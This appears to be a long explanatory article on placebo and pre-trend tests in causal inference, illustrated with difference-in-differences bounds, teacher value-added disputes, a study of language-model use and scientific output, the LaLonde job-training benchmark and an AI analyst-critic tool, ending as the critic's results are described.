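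A reasonable reply is that a small placebo estimate makes a large main estimate more credible even if the two do not differ significantly, though less so when the placebo estimate is imprecise. Gelman also expects that true placebo effects in observational data are rarely exactly zero, so almost every study would fail a placebo test with enough data.

The equivalence tests proposed by Hartman and Hidalgo deal with both problems. The researcher states the largest difference that would be harmless, called the equivalence range. In the simplest version, two one-sided tests then have to reject the hypotheses that the true difference lies above the range and that it lies below it. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval is inside the range. Suppose two studies both estimate a lead of −0.5, and a difference of up to 1 in either direction would be harmless:

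| Standard error of the lead | Usual pre-trend test | Equivalence test, range ±1 | Smallest range the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Pass | Fail | ±2.8 |
| 0.2 | Fail | Pass | ±0.8 |

An imprecise study is more likely to pass the usual test than a precise one. Hartman and Hidalgo cite a study of Los Angeles voters whose polling places had moved. It had so many voters that tiny differences between the groups were statistically significant, and its researchers had to ask readers to look at the size of the differences instead.

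The choice of range is a matter of judgement. Hartman and Hidalgo prefer to base it on knowledge of the subject. Otherwise they suggest using the size of the estimated effect, since a larger difference could explain the whole result. If neither is available, they default to 0.36 standard deviations. That would be far too generous for many policies, whose effects are often smaller, and they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a limit on bias. They recommend reporting the smallest range that the data support, as in the last column, so that readers can apply their own standard.

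Even a small difference between leads can matter in an event study, because drift accumulates. A drift of 0.5 a year adds up to a bias of 5 after ten years. *Nothing to see here?* therefore proposes measuring how much a drift would change the estimated effect. The researcher re-estimates the effect, allowing for a more complex difference in trends than expected, such as a straight-line drift, and checks that the new estimate is within a stated distance of the original. In the example above, the effect would fall from 4 to 2. The method suggested that earlier studies of the American rule that lets young adults stay on their parents' health insurance may have overstated the gain in coverage.

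### Allowing for a drift instead of testing for one

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, drop the assumption that the drift is zero. In one version of their method, the researcher assumes that the gap would have changed after the treatment by no more than some multiple, M̄, of its largest change beforehand:

largest yearly change after the treatment ≤ M̄ × largest yearly change before it

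The changes after the treatment here mean the changes in the gap that would have happened without it. In the speed-limit example, the gap changed by −2 and then by +1 before the law, so the largest change, ignoring sign, was 2. If M̄ is 1, the gap could have changed by up to 2 a year without the law, or up to 4 by the end of the second year.

| M̄ | Effect in the first year | Effect in the second year |
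|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | −5 | −8 |
| 1 | −7 to −3 | −12 to −4 |
| 2 | −9 to −1 | −16 to 0 |
| 2.5 | −10 to 0 | −18 to +2 |

The researcher can then report how large M̄ has to be before the conclusion fails. Here the conclusion that the law saved lives holds for its first year if M̄ is below 2.5, and for its second year if M̄ is below 2. Rambachan and Roth suggest 1 as a natural benchmark when a study has about as many periods before the treatment as after it. In an example from *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent research, the finding of a positive effect fails only when M̄ reaches about 2.

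These ranges leave out sampling error, which Rambachan and Roth include in their confidence intervals. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* notes that these intervals tend to be wider when the leads are imprecise, so a study no longer benefits from imprecision.

Researchers worried about a slow long-run trend can use another version, which extends the earlier drift in a straight line and allows its slope to change by at most M from one period to the next. In the example with a drift of 3 a year, setting M to 0 subtracts 3 from the estimate, so the useless policy would show no effect on average. Setting M to 1 allows a bias of 2 to 4.

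The largest earlier change may also be an outlier. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the method so that the limit can depend on a weighted average of the earlier changes. In the speed-limit example, the average size of the two changes is 1.5, so an M̄ of 1 would put the first-year effect between −6.5 and −3.5.

Neither choice protects against something new that happens at the same time as the treatment. If the gap had been perfectly steady before the speed limits changed, the method would allow no drift afterwards for any value of M̄, even if the state had hired its extra traffic police that year. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) also shows that if people may have anticipated a policy, researchers cannot use the data to separate their reactions from a drift, so they do not know what to multiply by M̄. The paper proposes varying the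 assumptions about anticipation and drift together.

### The case for keeping the test

Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, worry that researchers will take these criticisms as a reason to stop testing. They object that the alternative, using bounds based on the earlier drift, assumes that this drift is always a guide to the later one, however badly the groups diverged. If two states have moved in completely different ways for ten years, there may be little reason to think that the same forces affect both, and no reason to trust any bound based on their past.

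Their own assumption is conditional. If the drift before the treatment is below an acceptable level, which the researcher sets in advance, then the drift afterwards is no worse. If it is above that level, they assume nothing about the later drift. The researcher therefore has to test whether the earlier drift is acceptable, and should not report an effect if it is not. For a study that passes, the interval is:

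estimated effect ± (allowance for the earlier drift + allowance for sampling error)

When the researcher measures the earlier drift by its largest yearly change, the first allowance equals the one in Rambachan and Roth's method with M̄ set to 1. In the speed-limit example, the average effect over the two years is −6.5, and the allowance for drift is 3.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw prove that in large samples these intervals, unlike the usual ones, contain the true effect at least 95% of the time among studies that pass. The selection problem largely disappears because the test now checks whether the drift is acceptably small rather than exactly zero. If the true drift is well below the acceptable level, nearly every sample passes, so there is almost no selection. The guarantee does not apply when the true drift is close to that level, but in their simulations the intervals also performed well there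 as long as the drift was acceptable.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw illustrate the method with a pilot programme in Vietnam that abolished elected district councils in some provinces. Before the change, trends in educational and cultural programmes were almost parallel, and trends in the use of tap water were slightly different. Both outcomes passed the test, with wider intervals than usual. Trends in agricultural advice centres had diverged so far that they did not report an effect estimate for that outcome. They say that the first two intervals, which contain zero, support the view that abolishing the councils had little effect. That repeats the mistake they want to correct in pre-trend tests, since a wide interval that contains zero may also contain large effects.

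They acknowledge that nobody can verify the conditional assumption any more than parallel trends, and they offer no general rule for setting the acceptable level. But setting a level in advance commits the researcher to ending the study if the pre-trend exceeds it. With Rambachan and Roth's bounds, a bad pre-trend only widens the interval.

### Comparing estimators on random placebo events

*An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Coglianese and Fang (2026), compares 13 of the many versions of difference-in-differences on real data with made-up events. They picked one random month in each year from 1992 to 2022 and pretended that something had happened that month in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They then estimated each event's "effect" on five economic outcomes over the following year, in more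 than 134,000 event studies.

The average true effect of a random event is zero, so the best estimator is the one whose estimates stay closest to zero. Coglianese and Fang measured this by the mean squared error, the average of the squared estimates. The table shows how much larger or smaller it was than for the standard difference-in-differences regression:

| Outcome | Matching | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Matrix completion |
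|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | +12% | −16% | −20% | −29% |
| Labour force participation | +19% | −10% | −11% | −28% |
| Employment growth, seasonally adjusted | −1% | +8% | +8% | +27% |
| Employment growth, unadjusted | +9% | −4% | −8% | −35% |
| House price growth | −9% | −60% | +25% | +52% |

Matching here compares the state with the five others closest to it in their share of foreign-born residents. Synthetic difference-in-differences weights earlier months as well as states. Matrix completion treats the missing outcomes as blanks in a table of states and months and fills them in from patterns in the rest of the table.

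Matrix completion had the smallest errors for three of the five outcomes but did worse than the standard regression for the other two. Coglianese and Fang attribute this to overfitting by the methods that use past outcomes more flexibly. One of these methods, generalised synthetic control, did worse than the standard regression for every outcome, and its mean squared error for seasonally adjusted employment growth was more than 100 times as large. Five recent estimators designed for policies that start at different times gave the same results as the standard regression, because with a single treated state they reduce to the same calculation.

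Other choices mattered as much as the estimator. Seasonal adjustment reduced the mean squared error for employment growth by an average of 23%. In one example with synthetic control, measuring effects relative to the last month before the event reduced it by 69%. Errors differed at least as much between states as between estimators. They were smaller in large, varied states such as Texas, Pennsylvania and Ohio than in unusual ones such as Nevada, Alaska and Hawaii, which are harder to approximate with other states.

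For the unemployment rate, the standard regression had a mean squared error of 1.56, so a typical placebo event appeared to change unemployment by about 1.2 percentage points. An estimated effect of one point in a single state is therefore weak evidence that a new law changed unemployment, even if the leads are flat. Coglianese and Fang advise researchers to run placebo events on their own data before choosing a method.

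Like the placebo states in the tobacco study, random events measure noise but not bias. Upward and downward drifts cancel out across random dates. But legislators choose when to pass laws, and if they tend to act when unemployment is already rising, the drifts will mostly run in the same direction. In that case, the estimator with the smallest errors on random events could still give a badly biased answer.

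## Teachers and AI writing tools: when a failed placebo test is disputed

A failed placebo test is stronger evidence than a passed one only if sound studies rarely fail. In a long dispute about measuring teachers, critics of one placebo test showed that sound studies could fail it routinely. In a newer dispute, about whether scientists who use language models publish more, both sides accept that placebo tests exposed a flaw in the original method, but they disagree about how much of the result the flaw explains.

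### Next year's teacher and last year's scores

A value-added model estimates how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores compared with what the same pupils would have scored with another teacher. Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, analyse a common version:

fifth-grade score = λ × fourth-grade score + effect of the fifth-grade teacher + everything else

The identifying assumption is that, among pupils with the same fourth-grade score, "everything else" does not differ systematically between teachers. It would fail if a head teacher gave one teacher the pupils who were about to improve anyway. Whether the assumption held mattered because policymakers wanted to use these estimates in decisions about teachers' pay and tenure.

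*Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (Rothstein, 2008) tested the assumption with future teachers. A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what pupils learned in fourth grade, so any such "effect" must come from the way schools sort pupils into classes. In North Carolina data, three widely used models failed the test, showing large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains.

Rothstein also found that the part of pupils' scores the model could not explain had a correlation of about −0.2 from one year to the next in both maths and reading. Pupils who do unusually well one year tend to fall back a little the next, so a teacher who receives many of them may look worse than he is. Rothstein concluded that policies based on these models "will reward or punish teachers who do not deserve it".

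Goldhaber and Chaplin reply that sorting does not always cause bias. Suppose two pupils both score 50 in fourth grade, but one scored 60 in third grade and the other 40. Spring results often arrive too late for assigning fifth-grade classes, so the school uses the third-grade scores and puts the first pupil with Ms Adams and the second with Mr Brown. In one version of Rothstein's test, the researcher checks whether, among pupils with the same fourth-grade score, fifth-grade teachers predict third-grade scores. Here Ms Adams's pupil scored 20 points higher in third grade than Mr Brown's, so the model fails. But if third-grade learning affects fifth-grade scores only through the fourth-grade score, the two pupils would do equally well with the same teacher, and comparing them is fair.

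The same can happen when a school keeps classmates together. If two pupils have the same fourth-grade score, the one who had the better fourth-grade teacher probably started from a lower third-grade score. A fifth-grade teacher who takes over that teacher's whole class will appear to have lowered its third-grade scores. Even assigning pupils to classes by fourth-grade scores alone can make the test fail, because the test adjusts for those scores with a straight line and the true relationships are curved.

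Goldhaber and Chaplin simulated 16,000 pupils in 200 schools, so they knew each teacher's true effect. In the table, a test statistic above 1.11 is significant at the 5% level, and the correlations allow for estimation error.

| What schools sorted pupils on (plus a random element) | Rothstein test | Test for actual bias | Correlation between estimated and true teacher effects |
|---|---|---|---|
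| Fourth- and third-grade scores | 8.34 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Fourth-grade scores and fourth-grade teacher | 8.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Fourth-grade scores | 1.27 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Fourth-grade teacher | 2.01 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| An unrecorded trait that affects fifth-grade scores | 1.00 | 3.34 | 0.60 |
| The unrecorded trait and fourth-grade scores | 0.97 | 2.02 | 0.47 |

The model fails Rothstein's test in the first four cases, where its estimates are sound, and passes in the last two, where they are badly biased. The unrecorded trait was unrelated to earlier scores, so a test based on those scores could not detect it. The size of a failure is not a good guide to bias either. When schools sorted only on fourth-grade scores, the false "effects" of future teachers varied slightly more than the estimated effects of current ones (standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.14).

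These simulations do not show that North Carolina's estimates were sound. They assume that last year's score captures everything relevant about earlier learning, but a test score is a noisy measure. If two pupils both scored 50 last year, the one who scored higher the year before probably knows more. Goldhaber and Chaplin say that statistical corrections for this noise exist, and they describe a more direct check, adding the third-grade score to the value-added model. If the estimated teacher effects barely change, sorting pupils on that score did little to bias them. Rothstein has also written that the test is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias.

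### Teachers who change schools

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff tried to measure the bias directly in 2014, using records from New York City. When a teacher with a high value-added estimate moves to a new school or grade, the average score of the whole grade there should rise by the amount the estimate implies. Averaging over the grade removes the effect of sorting pupils between its classrooms. Scores changed about as predicted, and the researchers concluded that the bias from sorting was negligible. Most school districts have the records to repeat this check, according to *Do higher scoring students get assigned higher value-added teachers?*, a commentary from NCTQ, an American group that studies teacher quality.

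Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got the same result. He then ran a placebo test on pupils' scores from the year before, which a newly arrived teacher should not have affected. Grades that gained teachers with high estimates had also gained better-prepared pupils. After adjusting for this, Rothstein put the variance of the bias at perhaps 10% to 35% of the variance of teachers' effects. That would make the typical error about a third to three-fifths as large as the typical difference between teachers.

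Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, a reply with the same main title, accept that the correlation exists but not that it reveals a bias. They simulated data in which all their assumptions held and found the same correlation. They attribute it to the researcher using the same test scores twice. Suppose a teacher taught fourth grade last year, when the whole school happened to do well, and moves up to fifth grade this year. Last year's scores raise the teacher's value-added estimate, and they are also the earlier scores of this year's fifth-graders. One lucky year therefore makes the teacher look better and the pupils look better prepared. If some of the pupils were also in that teacher's fourth-grade class, the teacher's true effect on their earlier scores is not zero.

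In an earlier response, also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty and colleagues report that Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger reproduced both sides' findings in Los Angeles and saw no reason to doubt the original conclusion.

The choice between negligible and moderate bias therefore depends on whether to adjust for pupils' earlier scores. Adjusting is right if the pupils were better prepared, but it adds error if the correlation comes from using the scores twice. A simulation that produces some correlation without bias does not settle this unless the simulated correlation is as large as the real one. A more direct approach is to estimate each teacher's value-added without any of the scores used in the placebo test and see whether the correlation remains.

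### Scientists who start using language models

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They could not observe who used a language model, so they built a detector that compares the words in an abstract with those typical of human writing and of GPT-3.5 rewrites. They counted authors as adopters from the month of their first flagged abstract and compared them with similar authors who had no flagged papers. After adoption, output was 36% higher on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% higher on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% higher on SSRN (social science and law).

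Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that this way of dating adoption would produce a jump even if language models had no effect. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that at least one of n papers in a month gets a flag is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first flag is therefore likely to fall in a month when the author submitted a lot. The month before it, which serves as the baseline, had no flagged papers and so was probably a quiet one. Later months can be busy or quiet. Suppose an author averages one paper a month throughout, with random variation, and the detector flags 20% of papers:

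| Month | Average number of papers |
|---|---|
| Month before the first flag (baseline) | 0.8 |
| Month of the first flag | 1.9 |
| Any later month | 1.0 |

Output appears to rise by 25% after adoption, from 0.8 to 1.0, although the author's habits never changed. The apparent rise comes from low output in the baseline month. Including authors who never get a flag does not correct for this, because all their months are flag-free and their output looks flat. Prolific authors do get flagged sooner, but that alone would not create a jump, because the regression compares each author with the same author's earlier output.

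If output varies in the same way as in this example (a Poisson distribution), the false rise depends only on the flag rate:

false rise in log output = −log(1 − p)

The published graph left out the month of the first flag. Renault and colleagues restored it and found the sharp spike that their explanation predicts. They also simulated 100,000 authors whose productivity never changed. The usual 5% test found a positive effect in 99.8% of cases when they dated adoption from the first flag, and in 4.9% when they picked the date at random.

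They then rebuilt the arXiv study and replaced the detector with rules that could not identify users of language models. One rule flagged papers at random, and another flagged abstracts containing the word "data", "paper" or "find". In a third test, they ran the original detector on papers from January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

| Rule for flagging papers | Average rise in log output | As a percentage |
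|---|---|---|
| Language model detector | 0.36 | 43% |
| "Data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
| Random | 0.30 | 35% |
| Detector, before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

In a later version, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026, *Scientific production in the era of large language models*) reversed the detector, counting authors as adopters from their first paper that did not look AI-written. Output still appeared to rise. They call the apparent increase an artefact of the rule used to date adoption, but say their results do not imply that language models have no effect on productivity.

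### What a matching placebo proves

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied to the original comment in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They concede that the artefact is real but argue that a placebo matching the main result "does not establish a null". If scientists do write more after adopting a language model, even a random flag will tend to land in their more productive months, so the placebo would pick up part of the real effect. As evidence, they show that authors whom the detector classifies as adopters are 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the placebo adopters as chance would predict, even among authors with similar output before ChatGPT.

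That overlap is weak evidence of a real effect, because any author who wrote more papers in 2023, for whatever reason, had more chances to be flagged both by the detector and at random. Contamination also cannot explain the rise before ChatGPT or the one in the simulation.

Their second argument is stronger. The size of the artefact depends on the flag rate, so a fair placebo has to flag papers as often as the detector does. They ran random flags at the detector's own rate and measured how much higher output rose with the detector:

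| Detector setting | Share of papers flagged | Rise beyond the random placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 14.7% | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) |
| Stricter threshold | 5.4% | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.24) |

These figures correspond to about 13% and 20% more papers. The results of Renault and colleagues agree with the 13% figure. Their random flags gave a rise of 0.16 when they flagged 10% of papers and 0.31 when they flagged 20%, which suggests a rise of about 0.23 at the detector's rate. Their detector gave a rise of 0.36, which is 0.13 higher.

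The artefact thus seems to account for roughly two thirds of the rise at the usual threshold. Kusumegi and colleagues call it "small relative to the measured association", which is hard to reconcile with their own calibration. Even the formula, which a real effect cannot affect, gives 0.16 at a flag rate of 14.7%. At the stricter threshold it gives only 0.06, so their description fits better there.

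Matching the overall flag rate may not reproduce the artefact exactly. If a detector flags 5% of papers by half of authors and 25% by the other half, perhaps because their writing styles differ, the overall rate is 15%, but most of the authors it counts as adopters will come from the second half, for whom the formula gives a false rise of 0.29. Kusumegi and colleagues partly address this by also matching the spike in the month of the first flag and using all earlier months as the baseline. The remaining excess was 0.10 at the usual threshold and 0.13 at the stricter one.

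They also tried four designs that avoid the quiet baseline month or build it into the comparison, and ran each on data from before ChatGPT as a placebo test:

| Design | After ChatGPT | Before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Authors flagged in 2023: output in early 2024 against early 2022 | +17% (usual threshold), +25% (stricter) | −1%, 0% |
| Newly flagged authors against authors with equal output that month and no flag so far | +7% | Not significant in any month |
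| Flagging the most AI-like papers against flagging the least AI-like, at the same low rate | 15% apart | Zero or negative |
| Output this quarter against the share of strongly AI-like papers last quarter | Coefficient of +0.07 | −0.10 (p = 0.15) |

The first design has no control group, so a general rise in submissions between 2022 and 2024 could explain its result. The placebo in the last design is too imprecise to be very useful. A coefficient of −0.10 with a p-value of 0.15 implies a standard error of about 0.07, so the test would detect a bias as large as the main estimate only about one time in six. The second design is more convincing. Kusumegi and colleagues regard its 7% estimate as a lower bound, because some of the control group were already using language models or soon would be.

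None of these designs accounts for why people adopt language models. A scientist with several nearly finished papers may start using one to polish them, and would have published more that year anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues say that none of their estimates is causal, although they concluded in 2025 that using language models "accelerates manuscript output". Other studies that infer adoption from the text of papers provide limited support. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes one that found output 15% higher among adopters in 2023 and 36% higher in 2024, but the same kind of selection may affect it. Renault and colleagues recommend recording directly when people start using the tools, or studying institutions that give some people access before others.

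### Finding out why a test failed

A placebo test can fail because the main estimate is biased, because the treatment affects the placebo, because the placebo analysis has its own bias, or by chance.

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out, by repeating the test on new data. The correlation between teachers' moves and pupils' earlier scores appeared in both North Carolina and Los Angeles, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Chance is more plausible when a study fails only one of many tests, since a sound study will fail at least one of ten independent tests about 40% of the time at the 5% significance level.

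If a placebo test fails because the treatment affects the placebo, the failure should disappear in cases where such an effect is impossible. A researcher could drop teachers who moved between grades within a school and keep those who came from elsewhere, who cannot have taught the pupils before. For the study of scientists, a researcher could randomly flag 15% of papers from 2020 to 2022 to measure the artefact in real publication records without any contribution from ChatGPT.

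Researchers can check whether a placebo test is itself biased by running it on simulated data in which the main method is known to work. In the dispute over teachers, the placebo test failed on such data, which counts against the test. When Renault and colleagues simulated authors whose output never changed, the main method found an effect, which is evidence that the method was at fault. Researchers can also remove the suspected flaw, for example by allowing a curved relationship between third- and fourth-grade scores. If the model still fails the placebo test, that flaw was not the whole explanation.

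If the main estimate is biased, correcting the problem should change it by roughly the amount the placebo test suggests. The estimated rise in scientists' output fell from 36% to between 7% and 25% in designs that avoid the quiet baseline month. That is the expected direction if the month had inflated the estimate, though these designs do not all measure quite the same thing. Comparing estimates with experimental results is a more direct check. Goldhaber and Chaplin cite work by Kane and Staiger, who found that some value-added models gave estimates similar to those from experiments, regardless of how the models might do on Rothstein's test.

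## Job training: do estimates that pass their checks match the experiment?

If an experiment has measured the effect of a programme, researchers can estimate the same effect without using the experiment's control group. They can then run the usual falsification tests and see whether the estimates that pass are the accurate ones.

Economists have done this most often with the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme of the mid-1970s. It gave temporary jobs to people with very poor prospects: women who had been on welfare for years, former drug addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. The organisers randomly assigned qualified applicants to a job or to a control group that got nothing from the programme, so the difference in the groups' later earnings is an unbiased estimate of the programme's effect.

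### Replacing the control group with a survey

LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, put the control group aside and replaced it with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). He then checked whether the methods economists normally used would recover the experimental answer. The men's average earnings show how far apart the groups were:

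| Men | 1975 (before) | 1978 (after) | Trainees' 1978 earnings minus this group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | $3,066 | $5,976 | |
| Experimental controls | $3,027 | $5,090 | +$886 |
| CPS | $13,650 | $14,846 | −$8,870 |
| PSID | $19,056 | $21,542 | −$15,566 |

The programme raised the men's earnings by $886, but a simple comparison with the CPS men suggests that it lowered them by $8,870 a year. The experimental controls earned $9,756 less than the CPS men. They had no training, so none of this gap is an effect of the programme, and all of it is bias. The simple comparison gives the sum of the true effect and this bias (886 − 9,756 = −8,870).

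Comparing the untrained controls with a survey group is a placebo test, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) uses it to measure what economists call evaluation bias. The test is close to ideal because random assignment separated the controls from the trainees, so the two groups share the same bias. However, only someone who has run the experiment can do it.

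Most later studies use a subset of 185 male trainees and 260 controls for whom earnings in 1974 are also available. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) report an experimental effect of $1,794 in this subset. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) gave the same data to an AI analyst and report naive differences of −$8,498 with the CPS and −$15,205 with the PSID.

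The benchmark is itself imprecise. The standard error was $476 in LaLonde's larger male sample, which implies a standard error of roughly $600 in the subset, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about $600 to $3,000.

### Accurate estimates that fail and inaccurate ones that pass

LaLonde had one year of earnings from before the programme, 1975, and used it as a placebo outcome. The table shows his results for women, adjusted for age, schooling and race, with standard errors in brackets.

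| Comparison group for the female trainees | Gap in 1975 earnings (true effect zero) | Estimated effect on 1979 earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental controls | −$22 (122) | $861 (306) |
| PSID, on welfare and not working | −$100 (208) | $2,915 (543) |
| CPS, on welfare and not working | −$780 (283) | $756 (716) |
| PSID, on welfare | −$1,515 (224) | $870 (484) |
| CPS, on welfare | −$2,332 (256) | −$240 (536) |
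| CPS, all women | −$5,813 (309) | −$2,650 (365) |

With PSID women on welfare as the comparison group, the estimate is within $20 of the experimental result. LaLonde says few economists would report it, because the same method finds that the trainees were already earning about $1,500 less than the comparison women before the programme began. Using CPS women who were on welfare and not working also produces an accurate estimate, but this group fails the pre-programme test too.

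The only survey group in the table that passes the placebo test gives an estimate more than three times too high. It passed because its earnings fell behind those of the experimental controls only after 1975, not because the test lacked power. With a standard error of $208, the test would almost certainly have detected a $2,000 gap in 1975 earnings. The experimental controls' average earnings rose from $877 in 1975 to $3,819 in 1979 without any training, while those of the PSID women rose from $937 to only $1,602. Women who apply to a work programme may be keener to find a job, or freer to take one, than other women on welfare. That difference would hardly show in a year when few women in either group earned much, so 1975 earnings were a poor placebo outcome for detecting it.

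For men, the placebo test indicated the bias better. Compared with all the CPS men, the trainees had an adjusted gap of −$4,654 in 1975, and the estimated effect in 1978 was −$4,416. For the PSID, the figures were −$7,624 and −$8,067. The 1975 gaps were only 11% and 14% smaller than the bias in the 1978 estimates, as measured against the experiment.

### Rejecting estimators by their errors before the programme

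LaLonde's results led many economists to conclude that only experiments could be trusted. Heckman and Hotz (1989), in *Choosing Among Alternative Nonexperimental Methods For Estimating The Impact Of Social Programs*, objected that these economists had not considered how a researcher would choose among competing estimators. They reanalysed the same programme and reported that simple specification tests eliminated the estimators that disagreed with the experiment. The main type of specification test is a placebo test on earnings from before the programme.

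Imbens and Xu write that the approach had limited influence because researchers could use it to rule out particularly bad estimators but not to choose among the rest. Several estimators may fit the earlier data reasonably well but rely on different assumptions about what happens later, and their estimates of the effect may differ.

A single programme is also weak evidence for a testing strategy, so Glazerman, Levy and Myers (2003), in *Nonexperimental versus Experimental Estimates of Earnings Impacts*, collected 12 studies like LaLonde's. The studies covered nine training and employment programmes and contained 1,150 estimates that could be compared with an experimental result. Only some of the studies included specification tests. In those, the average error was almost $2,900 a year for estimators that the tests rejected and just over $1,000 for those that passed.

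The tests evidently removed many of the worst estimates, but an error of $1,000 is still large for a training programme. Glazerman and colleagues give the example of Job Corps, which cost about $16,500 per trainee. Its evaluators justified that cost by estimating that the programme raised earnings by about $1,200 a year, and an estimate $800 lower would have reversed their conclusion.

Some of the remaining $1,000 comes from noise in the experiments rather than bias in the methods. LaLonde's experimental estimate for men has a standard error of $476, so even a method that always gave the true effect would miss it by about $380 on average. Four of the 12 studies in the review also concern the National Supported Work programme, so it is not fully independent of the case that started the argument.

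The average error also depended on the comparison group. It was under $900 when the group came from the trainees' local labour market and over $2,000 when it came from a national dataset such as the two LaLonde used.

### Close to $1,794 and still failing

In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba matched the trainees with similar people in LaLonde's surveys and got estimates close to the benchmark. Their success made the dataset a standard test for new methods. However, *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* found that matching estimates depend heavily on the choice of variables and sample.

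Matching relies on two conditions. The identifying assumption, unconfoundedness, is that among people with the same recorded characteristics, being in the programme is unrelated to what they would have earned without it. The second, overlap, is that every trainee has similar people in the comparison group. Researchers can check overlap by estimating each person's propensity score, the probability of being in the programme given those characteristics, and seeing whether trainees with high scores have counterparts in the survey. In both surveys, many high-scoring trainees had no counterparts.

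Imbens and Xu applied about ten methods, from ordinary regression to machine learning, before and after trimming the data to improve overlap. They then ran a placebo test with 1975 earnings as the outcome.

| Comparison group | Experimental benchmark | Adjusted estimates | Placebo test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | $1,794 | All positive, several close to the benchmark | Fail |
| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | All close to the benchmark | Fail |
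| PSID | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 | Fail |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | Close to one another, but all negative | Fail |

Trimming changes the benchmark because it removes trainees who have no counterpart in the survey. With the PSID, it removed 105 of the 185 trainees, and the programme had done much less for the 80 who remained. Trimming made the methods agree with each other in both surveys, but it brought them close to the experimental result only in the CPS. Without the experiment, a researcher could not tell which survey gave accurate estimates, because in both surveys the estimates agreed with each other and failed their placebo tests.

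One could argue that the CPS estimates are sound and the placebo test is at fault. The main analysis controls for earnings in both 1974 and 1975, but the placebo analysis cannot control for 1975 earnings because they are its outcome. Suppose two men earned the same in 1974, and one lost his job in 1975 and joined the programme because of it. The placebo test would compare these two men, and the trainee would have the lower 1975 earnings. The main analysis would compare the trainee with other men who lost their jobs in 1975, which may be a fair comparison. Trainees' earnings did fall before they entered the programme, from an average of about $2,900 two years before to $1,500 one year before among the men in the full experiment.

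Imbens and Xu acknowledge this possibility. The other possibility is that something unrecorded, such as perseverance, affects both who joins and what they earn, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Imbens and Xu's estimates for different types of trainee suggest that the average was right partly by luck. The estimated effects, based on trainees' characteristics, ranged from −$329 to $3,946 in the experiment and from −$5,693 to $7,364 with the CPS. The CPS estimates were too high for those who benefited most and too low for those who benefited least. Some of that spread may be noise, but errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

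Other checks can give a different result from the placebo test. *A joint test of unconfoundedness and common trends* (2024) combines a method that controls for earlier earnings with one that assumes parallel trends, and tests whether the assumptions of both hold. The test did not reject them on LaLonde's PSID data. When two methods use the same unsuitable comparison group, their agreement is not strong evidence that either is right.

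Imbens and Xu contrast the training data with a survey of lottery players in Massachusetts, where luck largely decided who won. They had six years of earnings from before the win, and used the first three as controls and the last three as placebo outcomes. The comparison between winners of smaller prizes and non-winners failed the placebo test before adjustment but passed afterwards, with placebo estimates close to zero. Large prizes reduced later earnings by as much as $8,000 a year. Several years of earnings help with the problem in the training data, because the placebo analysis can still control for earlier earnings. But the lottery study has no separate experimental benchmark, so its credibility comes from the lottery as well as from passing the placebo test.

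### An AI analyst and its critic

Chou and colleagues' paper describes oci-agent, a tool that Netflix uses to estimate effects from data without an experiment, such as whether a new kind of entertainment keeps subscribers from leaving. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main tests, acts as the "actor" and runs a fixed notebook of statistical code on the user's data. The same model then acts as the "critic", which reads the results and grades the estimate as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

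The critic mainly relies on two design diagnostics, neither of which is a placebo test. The balance diagnostic checks that the treated and untreated groups differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations on each recorded characteristic, after reweighting if necessary. The overlap diagnostic checks that people's propensity scores lie between 10% and 90%.

| Check | Question | Can it detect an unrecorded confounder? |
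|---|---|---|
| Balance | Do the groups look alike on recorded characteristics? | No |
| Overlap | Does each treated person have recorded counterparts? | No |
| Placebo outcome | Does the method find an effect where there is none? | Yes, if the confounder also affects the placebo outcome |

Chou and colleagues first tested the critic on 231 synthetic datasets from a 2016 competition. The true effects in these datasets are known, so they serve as positive controls, like the effects that drug safety researchers inject into their data. The critic passed 192 estimates and rejected 39. The estimates it passed had significantly smaller errors, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect at a rate closer to 95%.

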